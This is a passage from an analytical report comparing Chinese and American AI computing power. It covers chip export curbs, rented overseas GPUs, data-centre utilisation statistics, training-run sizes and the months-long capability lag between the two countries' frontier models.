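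The rule exempts one kind of use, recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. That is a large exception for a company like ByteDance. The same GPUs can rank videos in the daytime and train a language model at night, and a chip supplier would struggle to tell which they were doing.

Moonshot's case shows how much could depend on enforcement. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Buying the servers would have been illegal without a licence. If Moonshot was only renting the chips in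 Thailand, it is less clear whether using them was illegal.

Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If development time were inversely proportional to computing power, about half of Moonshot's useful computing would be abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that the share for Chinese companies as a whole is about a third.

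The report is a forecast by people close to a company that the rule harms, and it appeared a week after the rule took effect. It also mixes the effects of the chip rule with those of American developers' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Z.ai, the report's other example, had already missed a planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model, which one source partly blamed on those defences. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Still, the forecast is direct evidence that a Chinese frontier developer is short of chips it can use, and it involves no shortage of electricity in China.

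If Chinese customers leave, other companies could still rent the chips in Southeast Asia. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. If every Chinese tenant left, Chinese companies' usable computing power would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, although no chip would have moved or changed owners.

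### How much of the total frontier developers use

Counting the chips that American AI developers own understates the computing power of some and overstates that of others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta own vast numbers of chips but use many of them for other things. Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates in mid-2025 suggested that Meta was using about half of its AI computing for recommendations.

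Epoch AI has tentatively estimated how much each of the five largest developers could use at the end of 2025.

| Users | H100e available | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | rented |
| Google DeepMind | probably a little under 2 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | probably less than OpenAI | mostly Meta's own |
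| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | mostly its own |
| All Chinese companies, chips in China | 1.8 million | bought, smuggled or made in China |
| All Chinese companies, with rented chips | 2.8 million | as above, plus rented abroad |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres (1.9 GW), from which Epoch AI could estimate its number of chips. OpenAI had 10–15% of the computing power in operation worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five developers together probably had less than half of it.

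Understanding AI's article *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. The table supports this if the Chinese figure covers only chips in China. If the figure also includes chips rented abroad, OpenAI has about 60% as much. The comparison favours China, because ChinaTalk counts chips delivered, while OpenAI's figure covers data centres that were running. China's total also includes the computing power used for the country's recommendation systems, surveillance networks and chatbots.

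OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e of computing power at the end of 2023, and that has roughly quadrupled each year since. Epoch AI expects about the same growth in 2026, which would bring the total to nearly 7 million H100e. Chinese companies would have to more than double their combined computing power, at home and abroad, to match that.

Rental can also move computing power between American developers faster than anyone could build it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal increased Anthropic's computing power by about a sixth of the total for all chips in China, but did not change the American total.

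### How large a training run can be

A national total limits the size of a training run only if one developer can put all the chips to work on one model. The computation in a run is:

chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

If a training run lasts 90 days and achieves a third of the chips' rated speed, each H100 contributes about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of recent frontier models, then needs about 39,000 H100e. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan (about 37,500 H100e) would almost be enough. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 390,000 H100e, a seventh of the total that Chinese companies can use. If the largest runs keep growing about 4.2-fold a year, they will go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year and a half.

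China has enough chips for a run of that size, but they are spread among many users. Corvino's estimate of training demand includes five large developers, ten medium-sized ones, and five that are state-owned or close to the military. If those 20 shared the 2.8 million equally, each would have 140,000 for all purposes. ByteDance and Alibaba surely have more than an equal share, but other chips are in state computing centres, many of which are partly idle.

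Chips also arrive in ways that spread them among many buyers. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. One black-market dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates the more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 with one or two leading AI supercomputers. But the buyers can't combine their chips into one supercomputer unless they sell or lend them to each other, and different kinds of chips are hard to use in the same run.

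China's largest clusters also look small beside America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100e that xAI was aiming for, Horinger has about 100,000, enough for a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days under the same assumptions. Those assumptions may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

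Computing power is dispersed in the United States too. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e is about 11% of the roughly 15 million there. If China's largest developer had the same share of the 2.8 million available to Chinese companies, it would have about 310,000, less than a fifth of OpenAI's total. Most of the gap would therefore come from the difference in national totals. A Chinese developer would need 60% of the Chinese total to match OpenAI.

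Beijing could concentrate chips among fewer developers, as the American market is already doing through rental. That would help most with final training runs, which need many chips working together. Most experiments fit on smaller clusters, and developers spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Twenty developers with 100,000 chips each can run as many experiments as one developer with 2 million, but they will repeat many of the same ones unless they share the results. Chinese developers share more than American ones, since they publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so spreading chips out probably hinders their research less than it limits the size of their largest runs.

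## Utilisation rates

A count of H100-equivalents measures computing power as if every chip ran at its rated speed all the time, which no chip does. Since 2024, journalists and officials have put the share of Chinese capacity in use at anything from under 5% to 71%, but these percentages measure different things. Readers who conclude from them that China has much less computing power than it reports, or that it has a large reserve, tend to overlook this.

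### Racks, chips and jobs

Operators fill a new data centre with servers over months or years, so one measure of utilisation is rack occupancy, the share of racks that hold equipment. Another is busy time, the share of hours in which the installed chips are working. A working chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips, so engineers also measure achieved speed, the rate at which a job does useful arithmetic on a chip divided by the chip's rated speed.

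Suppose a centre has racks for 10,000 chips and the owner has installed 7,000. On average 3,500 of them are working, each at 60% of its rated speed. The centre then does the work of 2,100 chips at full speed. The owner can correctly report a utilisation rate of 70%, the share of rack space filled, while a critic can correctly report 21% by multiplying that share by the 50% of installed chips that are working and the 60% speed at which they run.

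These numbers are close to the Chinese averages. The industry ministry, MIIT, reported that 71.4% of racks were in use at the end of June 2026. Huxiu's *Beware the Computing Bubble* (2026) reports that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud told a Shanghai conference that Chinese AI centres keep their chips about half loaded, and that the chips reach about 60% of their rated speed. Multiplying these two figures gives about 30% of rated computing power, and multiplying that by the share of racks in use gives about 21%.

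China's official total of 2,185 EFLOPS counts chips, so an adjustment for utilisation should use the 30% rate and ignore empty racks, which contain no chips. At 30% utilisation, the total falls from the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s to about 660,000 running at full capacity.

Zhang's 60% looks high. CAICT, a government research institute, considers 40–50% of rated speed fairly excellent for a training cluster in its *Research Report on AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025). Tencent Cloud attributes the losses to networks, memory and scheduling, and says a network that drops 0.1% of its data packets can cut a large training job's efficiency by about half.

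Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, would add a measure for chips that customers have reserved. Customers can rent chips and leave them idle, so a centre can rent out all its chips while only half are in use. Zheng wants the industry to judge centres by the productive work their chips complete (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

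### The Chinese figures side by side

The lowest figure comes from the State Information Centre, a government body, and Pan cited it in *Tech war* in October 2024. The claim that up to 80% of new capacity is unused comes from Chinese news outlets. Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review repeated it in an investigation that AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarised. Reuters (2025) attributed its range of 20–30% to four unnamed sources.

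| Share in use | Period | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2024 | State Information Centre | Ordinary processors (CPUs) in privately held servers |
| As little as 20% | Early 2025 | Chinese news outlets | Newly built computing resources |
| 20–30% | July 2025 | Four sources of Reuters | Data centres, many backed by local governments; measure not stated |
| 36.8% | All of 2025 | CAICT | Hours of AI chip time |
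| About 30% | 2026 | Research institute of the server maker Inspur | AI data centres; measure not stated |
| Under 30% | 2026 | Zhang Jin, Tencent Cloud | Rated speed of AI chips, after idle time |
| 71.4% | June 2026 | MIIT | Racks in computing facilities of every kind |

The 71.4% figure is compatible with the figures around 30% because it measures rack use, while they measure chip use. Zhou and Tang (2026), in *China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, used the Chinese term for rack occupancy, which CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) translated as "rack utilization rate". English readers could easily miss the distinction because Xinhua's English report dropped the word "rack".

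The figure of under 5% describes different machines and has no bearing on AI chips.

The claim that 80% of new capacity is unused may be right for some sites. *500 AI Computing Centres Nationwide* (Saige Dadao, 2026) describes a western park where less than 20% of the racks are full in new halls for 100,000 Chinese-made chips. But the claim can hardly be right for all new capacity in 2026. China had 10.85 million standard racks in mid-2025, according to CAICT, and 15.56 million a year later, according to Xinhua. If only a fifth of the 4.7 million new racks were full, 94% of the older ones would have to be full to bring the average to 71.4%.

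CAICT's 36.8% is the most clearly defined figure for chips. It means that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025. But about 430,000 chips running all year would provide 3.8 billion hours, and CAICT's own report cites an estimate that Chinese buyers took more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024 alone. The 36.8% must therefore leave out most of the country's chips, probably including those that the big internet companies keep for themselves. The government's data is also incomplete. Its national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the country's 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59%, at the end of July 2026, according to *China's Total Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026).

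Using a utilisation rate of 36.8% instead of 20% in Nick Corvino's calculation for ChinaTalk would cut his estimate of China's chips from 2.8 million H100e to 1.5 million.

### How the percentages spread

The Strategist applies Reuters' 20–30% range to some western data centres, though Reuters did not limit it to the west. *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain idle* (Tom's Hardware, February 2026) reports a warning from Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the chipmaker SMIC, that data centres going up around the world could stay idle, as some Chinese ones from the early 2020s have. The article also mentions the 20–30% range, but Zhao gave no percentage. The article's range appears to come from Reuters, so the figures in all three publications probably come from the same source.

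The 80% figure has also changed in scope, from newly built computing resources to all data centres. In 2026 the bank JPMorgan reported an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, according to Guancha's *China's Computing Surplus Is a False Proposition* (2026). Guancha objects that this estimate lumps ordinary web hosting and supercomputers together with AI centres.

The official goal of 60% is also hard to use because it is unclear what it measures. The Strategist calls it a "60 percent increase in utilisation rates" in one place and a rate of more than 60% in another, and only the latter makes sense as a target. If the goal refers to racks, China has passed it, and the Strategist would be comparing racks with something else when it contrasts the goal with rates of 20–30% in the west.

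### Unusable capacity or a reserve

If 70% of China's AI computing power is idle, the country could in principle more than triple its AI computing work without buying more chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that China's industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a national cloud service to sell surplus computing power, and that officials wanted standard connections between public computing centres by 2028.

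Sceptics think much of the idle capacity is useless to the companies that need more computing power. Centres built for local governments often use a mixture of Chinese chips, and a former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that these work with only some models. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* explains that a program written for Nvidia's software will not run on Huawei's without changes, so the planned cloud may have to offer the two kinds of chips separately. Some operators also lack the skills for complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*.

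A centre's size also limits what it can do. CAICT says training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or more takes a cluster of at least 10,000 chips. It considers centres of around 100 PFLOPS, equivalent to about 100 H100s, adequate for adapting smaller models and serving users. Even if a national cloud worked perfectly, many local centres would therefore add capacity for inference rather than for training large models, though this could free larger clusters for training.

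Two experiments suggest that distance is less of an obstacle than incompatible chips. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 km apart with more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile reached 98% when it trained a 70-billion-parameter model across several centres. But in each case one company ran the test and could choose the equipment, while the operator of a cloud that joins hundreds of local centres can't.

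Some local centres have also found customers quickly. One in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei province, was more than 80% full three months after it began offering DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose Lichuan as a showcase, so it is probably not typical, but it shows that a small, remote centre can attract customers if it sells a service people want.

Some of China's idle capacity consists of empty racks, which contain no chips to switch on. About 4.4 million standard racks were empty in June 2026. Chinese statisticians count 2.5 kW as one standard rack, so the empty ones could supply about 11 GW to equipment, nearly five times what Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would need. Operators designed many of these racks for ordinary servers and would have to refit them for AI. Still, China has far more space and power ready than chips to put there, so the empty racks support the view that chips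 are the scarce input.

### Prices, queues and purchases

Rental prices, queues and new purchases can help tell the two explanations apart. If AI companies could use the idle chips, rental prices should fall, nobody should have to wait for computing power, and companies should buy fewer new chips. If they can't, prices and purchases should stay high while operators of the idle centres look for customers.

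Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that before 2026, the monthly rent for an H100 server in China fell from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan, a little under $2 an hour for each of its eight chips. One project manager told MIT Technology Review that "everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers" (TechSpot). At least part of the surplus was usable at that point, because the H100 is a good chip with mature software and its price should not have fallen this far if only poor chips were in surplus.

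Prices for 2026 are harder to find. The data company SMM launched an index of Chinese rental prices in November, but Yicai Global's report on the launch doesn't include any prices. The Business Times gives a November rent of $7.19 an hour for a B300, or about $2.90 per H100e, which is about 50% higher than the earlier Chinese price. That rent is for a different chip and probably a different market, so it is weak evidence that the glut has ended.

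The evidence on queues is stronger. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in 2026 that almost no cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle, according to Saige Dadao. Paratera, which rents out computing power, kept 90–95% of its capacity busy in 2025, and Huxiu reports that leading companies have orders running to 2028. An executive at Tencent's cloud business told the SMM conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. These companies all sell computing power and gain from an impression of scarcity. But *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) also finds a shortage of advanced capacity alongside idle lower-grade chips.

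Companies have kept buying too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and that all three spent more cash than they took in. It also forecasts that the data centre capacity Chinese cloud companies lease abroad will double between 2026 and 2029. SMIC's profit rose 262% in the second quarter, which the company attributed to demand for AI (Global Times, *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%*, 2026). Zhao, who had warned of idle data centres in February, explained the results.

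Purchases by local governments are much weaker evidence. Saige Dadao argues that superiors judge local officials by the money they invest and the racks and PFLOPS they build, while companies care about the cost of running a model. A city can therefore keep building even if nobody uses its last centre. Companies that spend their own cash on new chips, and go abroad for more, have a reason to rent idle chips at home first. They haven't done so on a large scale, which suggests that most of the idle capacity is a poor substitute for what they need, at least for frontier work. It could still be a reserve for running models for users.

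### American clusters

American chips also fall well short of their ratings. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an achieved speed of 38–43% of the rated speed on clusters of up to 16,000 H100s. Meta is one of the best-resourced developers, and its result is around the bottom of the range that CAICT considers excellent.

Nobody publishes a national figure for the share of time American AI chips are in use. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites draw 60–80% of their full power on average, which gives a rough idea but probably overstates chip use, because idle chips also draw power.

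Electricity use as a share of capacity also gives a rough utilisation rate for all data centres in each country. American data centres draw about 30 GW on average, or 54% of the 56 GW of capacity that Everlyn and colleagues expect the US to have at the end of 2026. Chinese data centres drew between 14 and 20 GW in 2025, or 58–83% of the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues count in China and 52–74% of the official rack capacity in mid-2025. The dates don't match exactly, and the capacity counts may leave out some small server rooms. Much of the power also goes to ordinary servers, so these rates are weak evidence of how heavily AI chips are used. But Chinese data centres could not use this much electricity if four fifths of them stood empty.

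Applying a utilisation rate to only one country distorts the comparison. At the end of 2025 the US had about 15 million H100e and China, by its official count, had 1.6 million, a ratio of 9 to 1. Cutting China's figure to 30% but not America's raises the ratio to 31 to 1. If American chips are busy 70% of the time and reach 40% of their rated speed, they deliver 28% of their rating, and the ratio returns to about 9 to 1.

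The 70% utilisation figure for the US is a guess based on power use, and the 30% figure for China may describe local data centres better than it describes Alibaba or ByteDance. If the large Chinese companies use their chips about as well as Meta does, a comparison needs no extra downward adjustment for the Chinese chips that matter most for frontier models.

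## Whether national totals predict the gap between models

If a country's electricity or chips determined how good its AI models were, the country with the larger total would have better models, and a larger difference would give it a longer lead. The usual measure of that lead is the capability lag, the number of months another country takes to match the leading country's best model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

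Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. No Chinese model led the index at any time.

That average ends before the releases of 2026, but later scores from Epoch AI give a newer estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first American model to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind. K3 was also about five points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap also equals a little over four months.

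The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the best Chinese model CAISI had tested was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

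The most recent estimate of the gap is the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are not, so this roughly compares the two countries. The comparison is inexact because Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind, is both open-weight and American.

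### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag depends heavily on the date, because it grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. American developers had passed its score in December 2025, so China was seven months behind. Moonshot released K3 the next day, which cut the lag to 4.4 months.

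It also matters which model stands for the country. Epoch AI's scores agree with CAISI that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and it scored nearly two points higher, which put it only five months behind. (The margins of error of the two Chinese models overlap, so K2.6 may not really have been better.)

The measured gap between models depends most on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI fixed its own list of tests before seeing any results. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, but tests that both models nearly ace can't show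 much of a gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train on them.

Old benchmarks also stop being useful as models improve, which makes it hard to follow the lag over several years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different tests for each generation of models and sets the best result of each to 100. By that method, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released it.

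Reasonable assessments of the same model can differ widely, as they did for Moonshot's K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

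Even in cyber security the lag seems to have shortened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises independent assessments from mid-2026 as a lag of three to eight months. Private benchmarks would add a couple of months to the upper end.

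### Turning a ratio into a lag

National totals come as ratios, so comparing them with a lag requires a conversion. Suppose that the quality of a country's models depends only on how much of some input it has, and that the input grows g-fold a year in both countries. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, the follower will reach the leader's present amount after L years, where g to the power L equals R. Taking logarithms gives

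predicted lag = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the predicted lag for a ratio of 8 is ln 8 ÷ ln 2.5 (2.08 ÷ 0.92), or about 2.3 years.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the same relationship but starts from what the models can do. It draws on data from METR, which measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which is about 4.5-fold growth a year. The lag is therefore ln(1.74) ÷ ln(4.5) = 0.37 years, or 4.4 months. The conversion gives a lag close to the others when the ratio describes the models themselves, so the problem comes from starting with national inputs.

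One problem is that models improve through better methods as well as more chips, so the same amount of computation produces a better model each year. Suppose better methods are worth a threefold increase in computation every year, and developers in both countries learn them at the same time. Effective computation then grows 2.5 × 3, or 7.5-fold, a year. The follower still has an eighth as much as the leader, but it reaches the leader's present level sooner, and the predicted lag falls from 27 months to 12.

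The ratio depends on which spending or chips one counts. Goldman Sachs's eight to one compares the AI investment of the largest cloud companies. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues, citing Stanford University's AI Index, give private AI investment in 2024 as $109.1 billion in the US and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost 12. Those figures leave out state money, which probably matters more in China. The gap in sales is similar, with Epoch AI estimating that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

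The table applies the formula to these ratios and to those for electricity and chips.

| Input | Ratio | Who has more | Predicted lag, chips only | Predicted lag, with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2024 | 8 | China | 27 months | 12 months |
| Electricity, 2025 | 2.3 | China | 11 months | 5 months |
| Spending on AI chips, 2025 | 4 | US | 18 months | 8 months |
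| AI investment by the largest cloud companies | 8 | US | 27 months | 12 months |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | 12 | US | 32 months | 15 months |
| AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad | 5.4 | US | 22 months | 10 months |
| AI chips, counting only those Chinese customers openly own | 15 | US | 35 months | 16 months |

Both electricity rows predict that American models trail Chinese ones, but American models are ahead by three to ten months. The table also understates the error in these predictions, because it assumes that each country's AI computing grows as fast as chip sales. If it grew 5% a year, as China's electricity consumption did in 2025, a ratio of 2.3 would mean a lag of 17 years.

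China has generated more electricity than the US since about 2011, but no Chinese model has yet led Epoch AI's index. China's extra power may start to matter once it has more chips.

The rows for spending and chips correctly predict the direction of the gap. Chips alone predict lags of 18 to 35 months, which is several times too long. Allowing for better methods shortens the predicted lags to 8 to 16 months, and the lower half of that range overlaps with the 8–10 months that private benchmarks suggest. The size of the error in predicting the lag from computing power therefore depends partly on which tests one trusts.

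The formula also converts a lag into a ratio of computing power. With effective computation growing 7.5-fold a year, a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to a ratio of about 2, and a lag of eight months to a ratio of about 4. Chinese developers are therefore doing about as well as if they had between a quarter and a half of the American computing power, although by the counts above they have between a fifteenth and a fifth.

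### What could make up the difference

AI Futures Project forecasts that the United States will be only three to six months ahead of China through 2028, despite having five times the computing power. Its main explanation is that no single developer has the national total. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China pools 10% of the world's total in one national project, and the leading American developer has 15–20%. The formula converts that ratio of 1.5 to 2 into a lag of two to four months.

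This explanation fits the scenario better than it fits 2026. China has not pooled its chips, which are still split among about 20 developers, yet its models are already about as close to American models as they are in the scenario. OpenAI has five to ten times as much computing power as DeepSeek, so the gap between individual companies is about as wide as the national one.

Copying probably explains more of the difference. AI Futures Project notes that companies learn each other's methods from published papers and model documentation, by using each other's models and by hiring each other's staff. A leader has to run the experiments that fail as well as the ones that succeed, while a follower can skip many of the failures. MiniMax, for example, spends more than twice as large a share of its research budget on final training runs as OpenAI does. If all Chinese developers divided their computing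 as MiniMax does, an eightfold gap in total computing would shrink to 3.4-fold in final runs, and the predicted lag would fall from 12 months to seven. With Z.ai's smaller share, the predicted lag would still be 11 months, so how developers divide their computing can explain only part of the difference.

Followers may also gain from distillation. Michael Kratsios of the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article argues that K3's results fit the accusation because the model came close to the frontier on general tests but was well behind at writing software exploits. But the same pattern could arise if Moonshot had focused on the skills that popular benchmarks measure, so it is weak evidence by itself. If distillation does matter, the lag also depends on how well American companies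 protect their models, which national electricity totals don't measure.

Chinese developers may also use computation more efficiently, though Epoch AI's estimates of training computation give this only limited support. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4, which came out four months earlier and used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 120 times as much. That gap seems to reflect xAI's unusually heavy use of computation more than Chinese efficiency, since GPT-5 scored three points higher than Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of its computation. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both American models speculative. Prices also give some support, as CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than a similarly capable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, but the difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

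National totals fit the size of the lag better than they fit its history. By Epoch AI's count of chip sales, China's share of the world's AI computing power had been falling, so the lag should have grown. Instead it shrank from 14 months in the spring of 2024 to between three and five months in the second half of 2026. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert called it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given the difference in computing power. He added that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, so the benchmarks may understate the American lead.

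### Other countries

India and Russia generate more electricity than any country except China and the US, and Iceland generates the most per person. None of them has a developer near the frontier. The United Arab Emirates has plentiful energy and money, and a state-backed institute there has tried to build leading models. Its Falcon-180B scored 111.7 on Epoch AI's index in September 2023, well below the 126.2 that GPT-4 scored six months earlier. So ample power is not enough to produce a frontier model, even when a government wants to use that power for AI.

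France generates about an eighth as much electricity as the US. In April 2026 the French developer Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. That 16-month lag falls within the formula's prediction for a ratio of 8, which is 12 months with better methods and 27 without. This match doesn't show that electricity explains the lag. India generates several times as much electricity as France, so by the same reasoning its models should be well ahead of Mistral's. France also has far fewer chips and far less investment than the US, so we can't tell from its lag which of these shortages matters.

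Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British, since the company has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. In its comparison of countries, Epoch AI listed DeepMind's models under both the US and the UK. It listed them under the US alone in a later table, published with its estimate that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the world for about three weeks in late 2025. Under the earlier labels, Britain shared the lead during those weeks while having less than a tenth of America's electricity, but under the later labels it had no frontier model.

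Neither label makes Britain's electricity relevant, because DeepMind can use its parent company's chips wherever they are. National investment figures have the same problem. Private AI investment in Britain was $4.5 billion in 2024, about half of China's, but much of the funding for DeepMind's models appears in Google's accounts.

### Why the two leaders can't settle it

Only China and the US have several developers near the frontier. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to show that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. This leaves only one comparison between leaders. The US is ahead of China in AI chips, investment and AI revenue, and also in air travel and wine production per person. Each of these would predict that the US has the better models, and one comparison can't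 show which of them cause its lead or how much of the lead each cause explains.

Measuring the same two countries every month adds little evidence, because they change little from one month to the next. Adding other countries helps only somewhat, because most have never produced a model whose lag could be measured. But leaving those countries out would bias the result, because it would exclude the ones that had plenty of electricity and built no models.

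A single comparison can still count against a strong claim. If having more electricity were enough to put a country in the lead, China would be ahead of the US, not behind it. The comparison fits the claim that having more computing power is enough, but it would also fit if investment or experienced researchers mattered more and the US had more of those too.

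## Better indicators for forecasting relative progress

Ranking countries by electricity picks the wrong leader in AI. Ranking them by chips picks the right one but makes its lead look too long. Forecasting the gap two years ahead takes narrower indicators, and a good one passes five tests:

1. Few unmeasured steps lie between it and the capability of models.
2. It changes before the models do.
3. Analysts can measure it the same way in both countries.
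4. Nobody can raise it cheaply without adding useful computation.
5. Whoever publishes it also publishes how wrong it might be.

The first two tests conflict. Benchmark scores are the most direct numerical measure of capability but give no advance warning, while memory factories give years of warning, but a lot can happen before their output is used to build a model. No single indicator passes every test, so a forecaster needs several.

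| Test | Installed capacity | Electricity output | Official EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to capability | No | No | Partly |
| Changes before models do | Only where power is short | Only where power is short | Partly |
| Measured alike | Roughly, after removing batteries | Nearly | No, the US publishes no total |
| Hard to inflate | No | Yes | No |
| Published with its uncertainty | No | No | No |

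Electricity output is the best of the three indicators, though politicians quote it least. It is only indirectly related to the AI models themselves, so it belongs in a forecast as an upper limit on the number of chips a country can run. Official EFLOPS figures are more directly related to the models, but a change of number format raised China's AI total almost ninefold in half a year.

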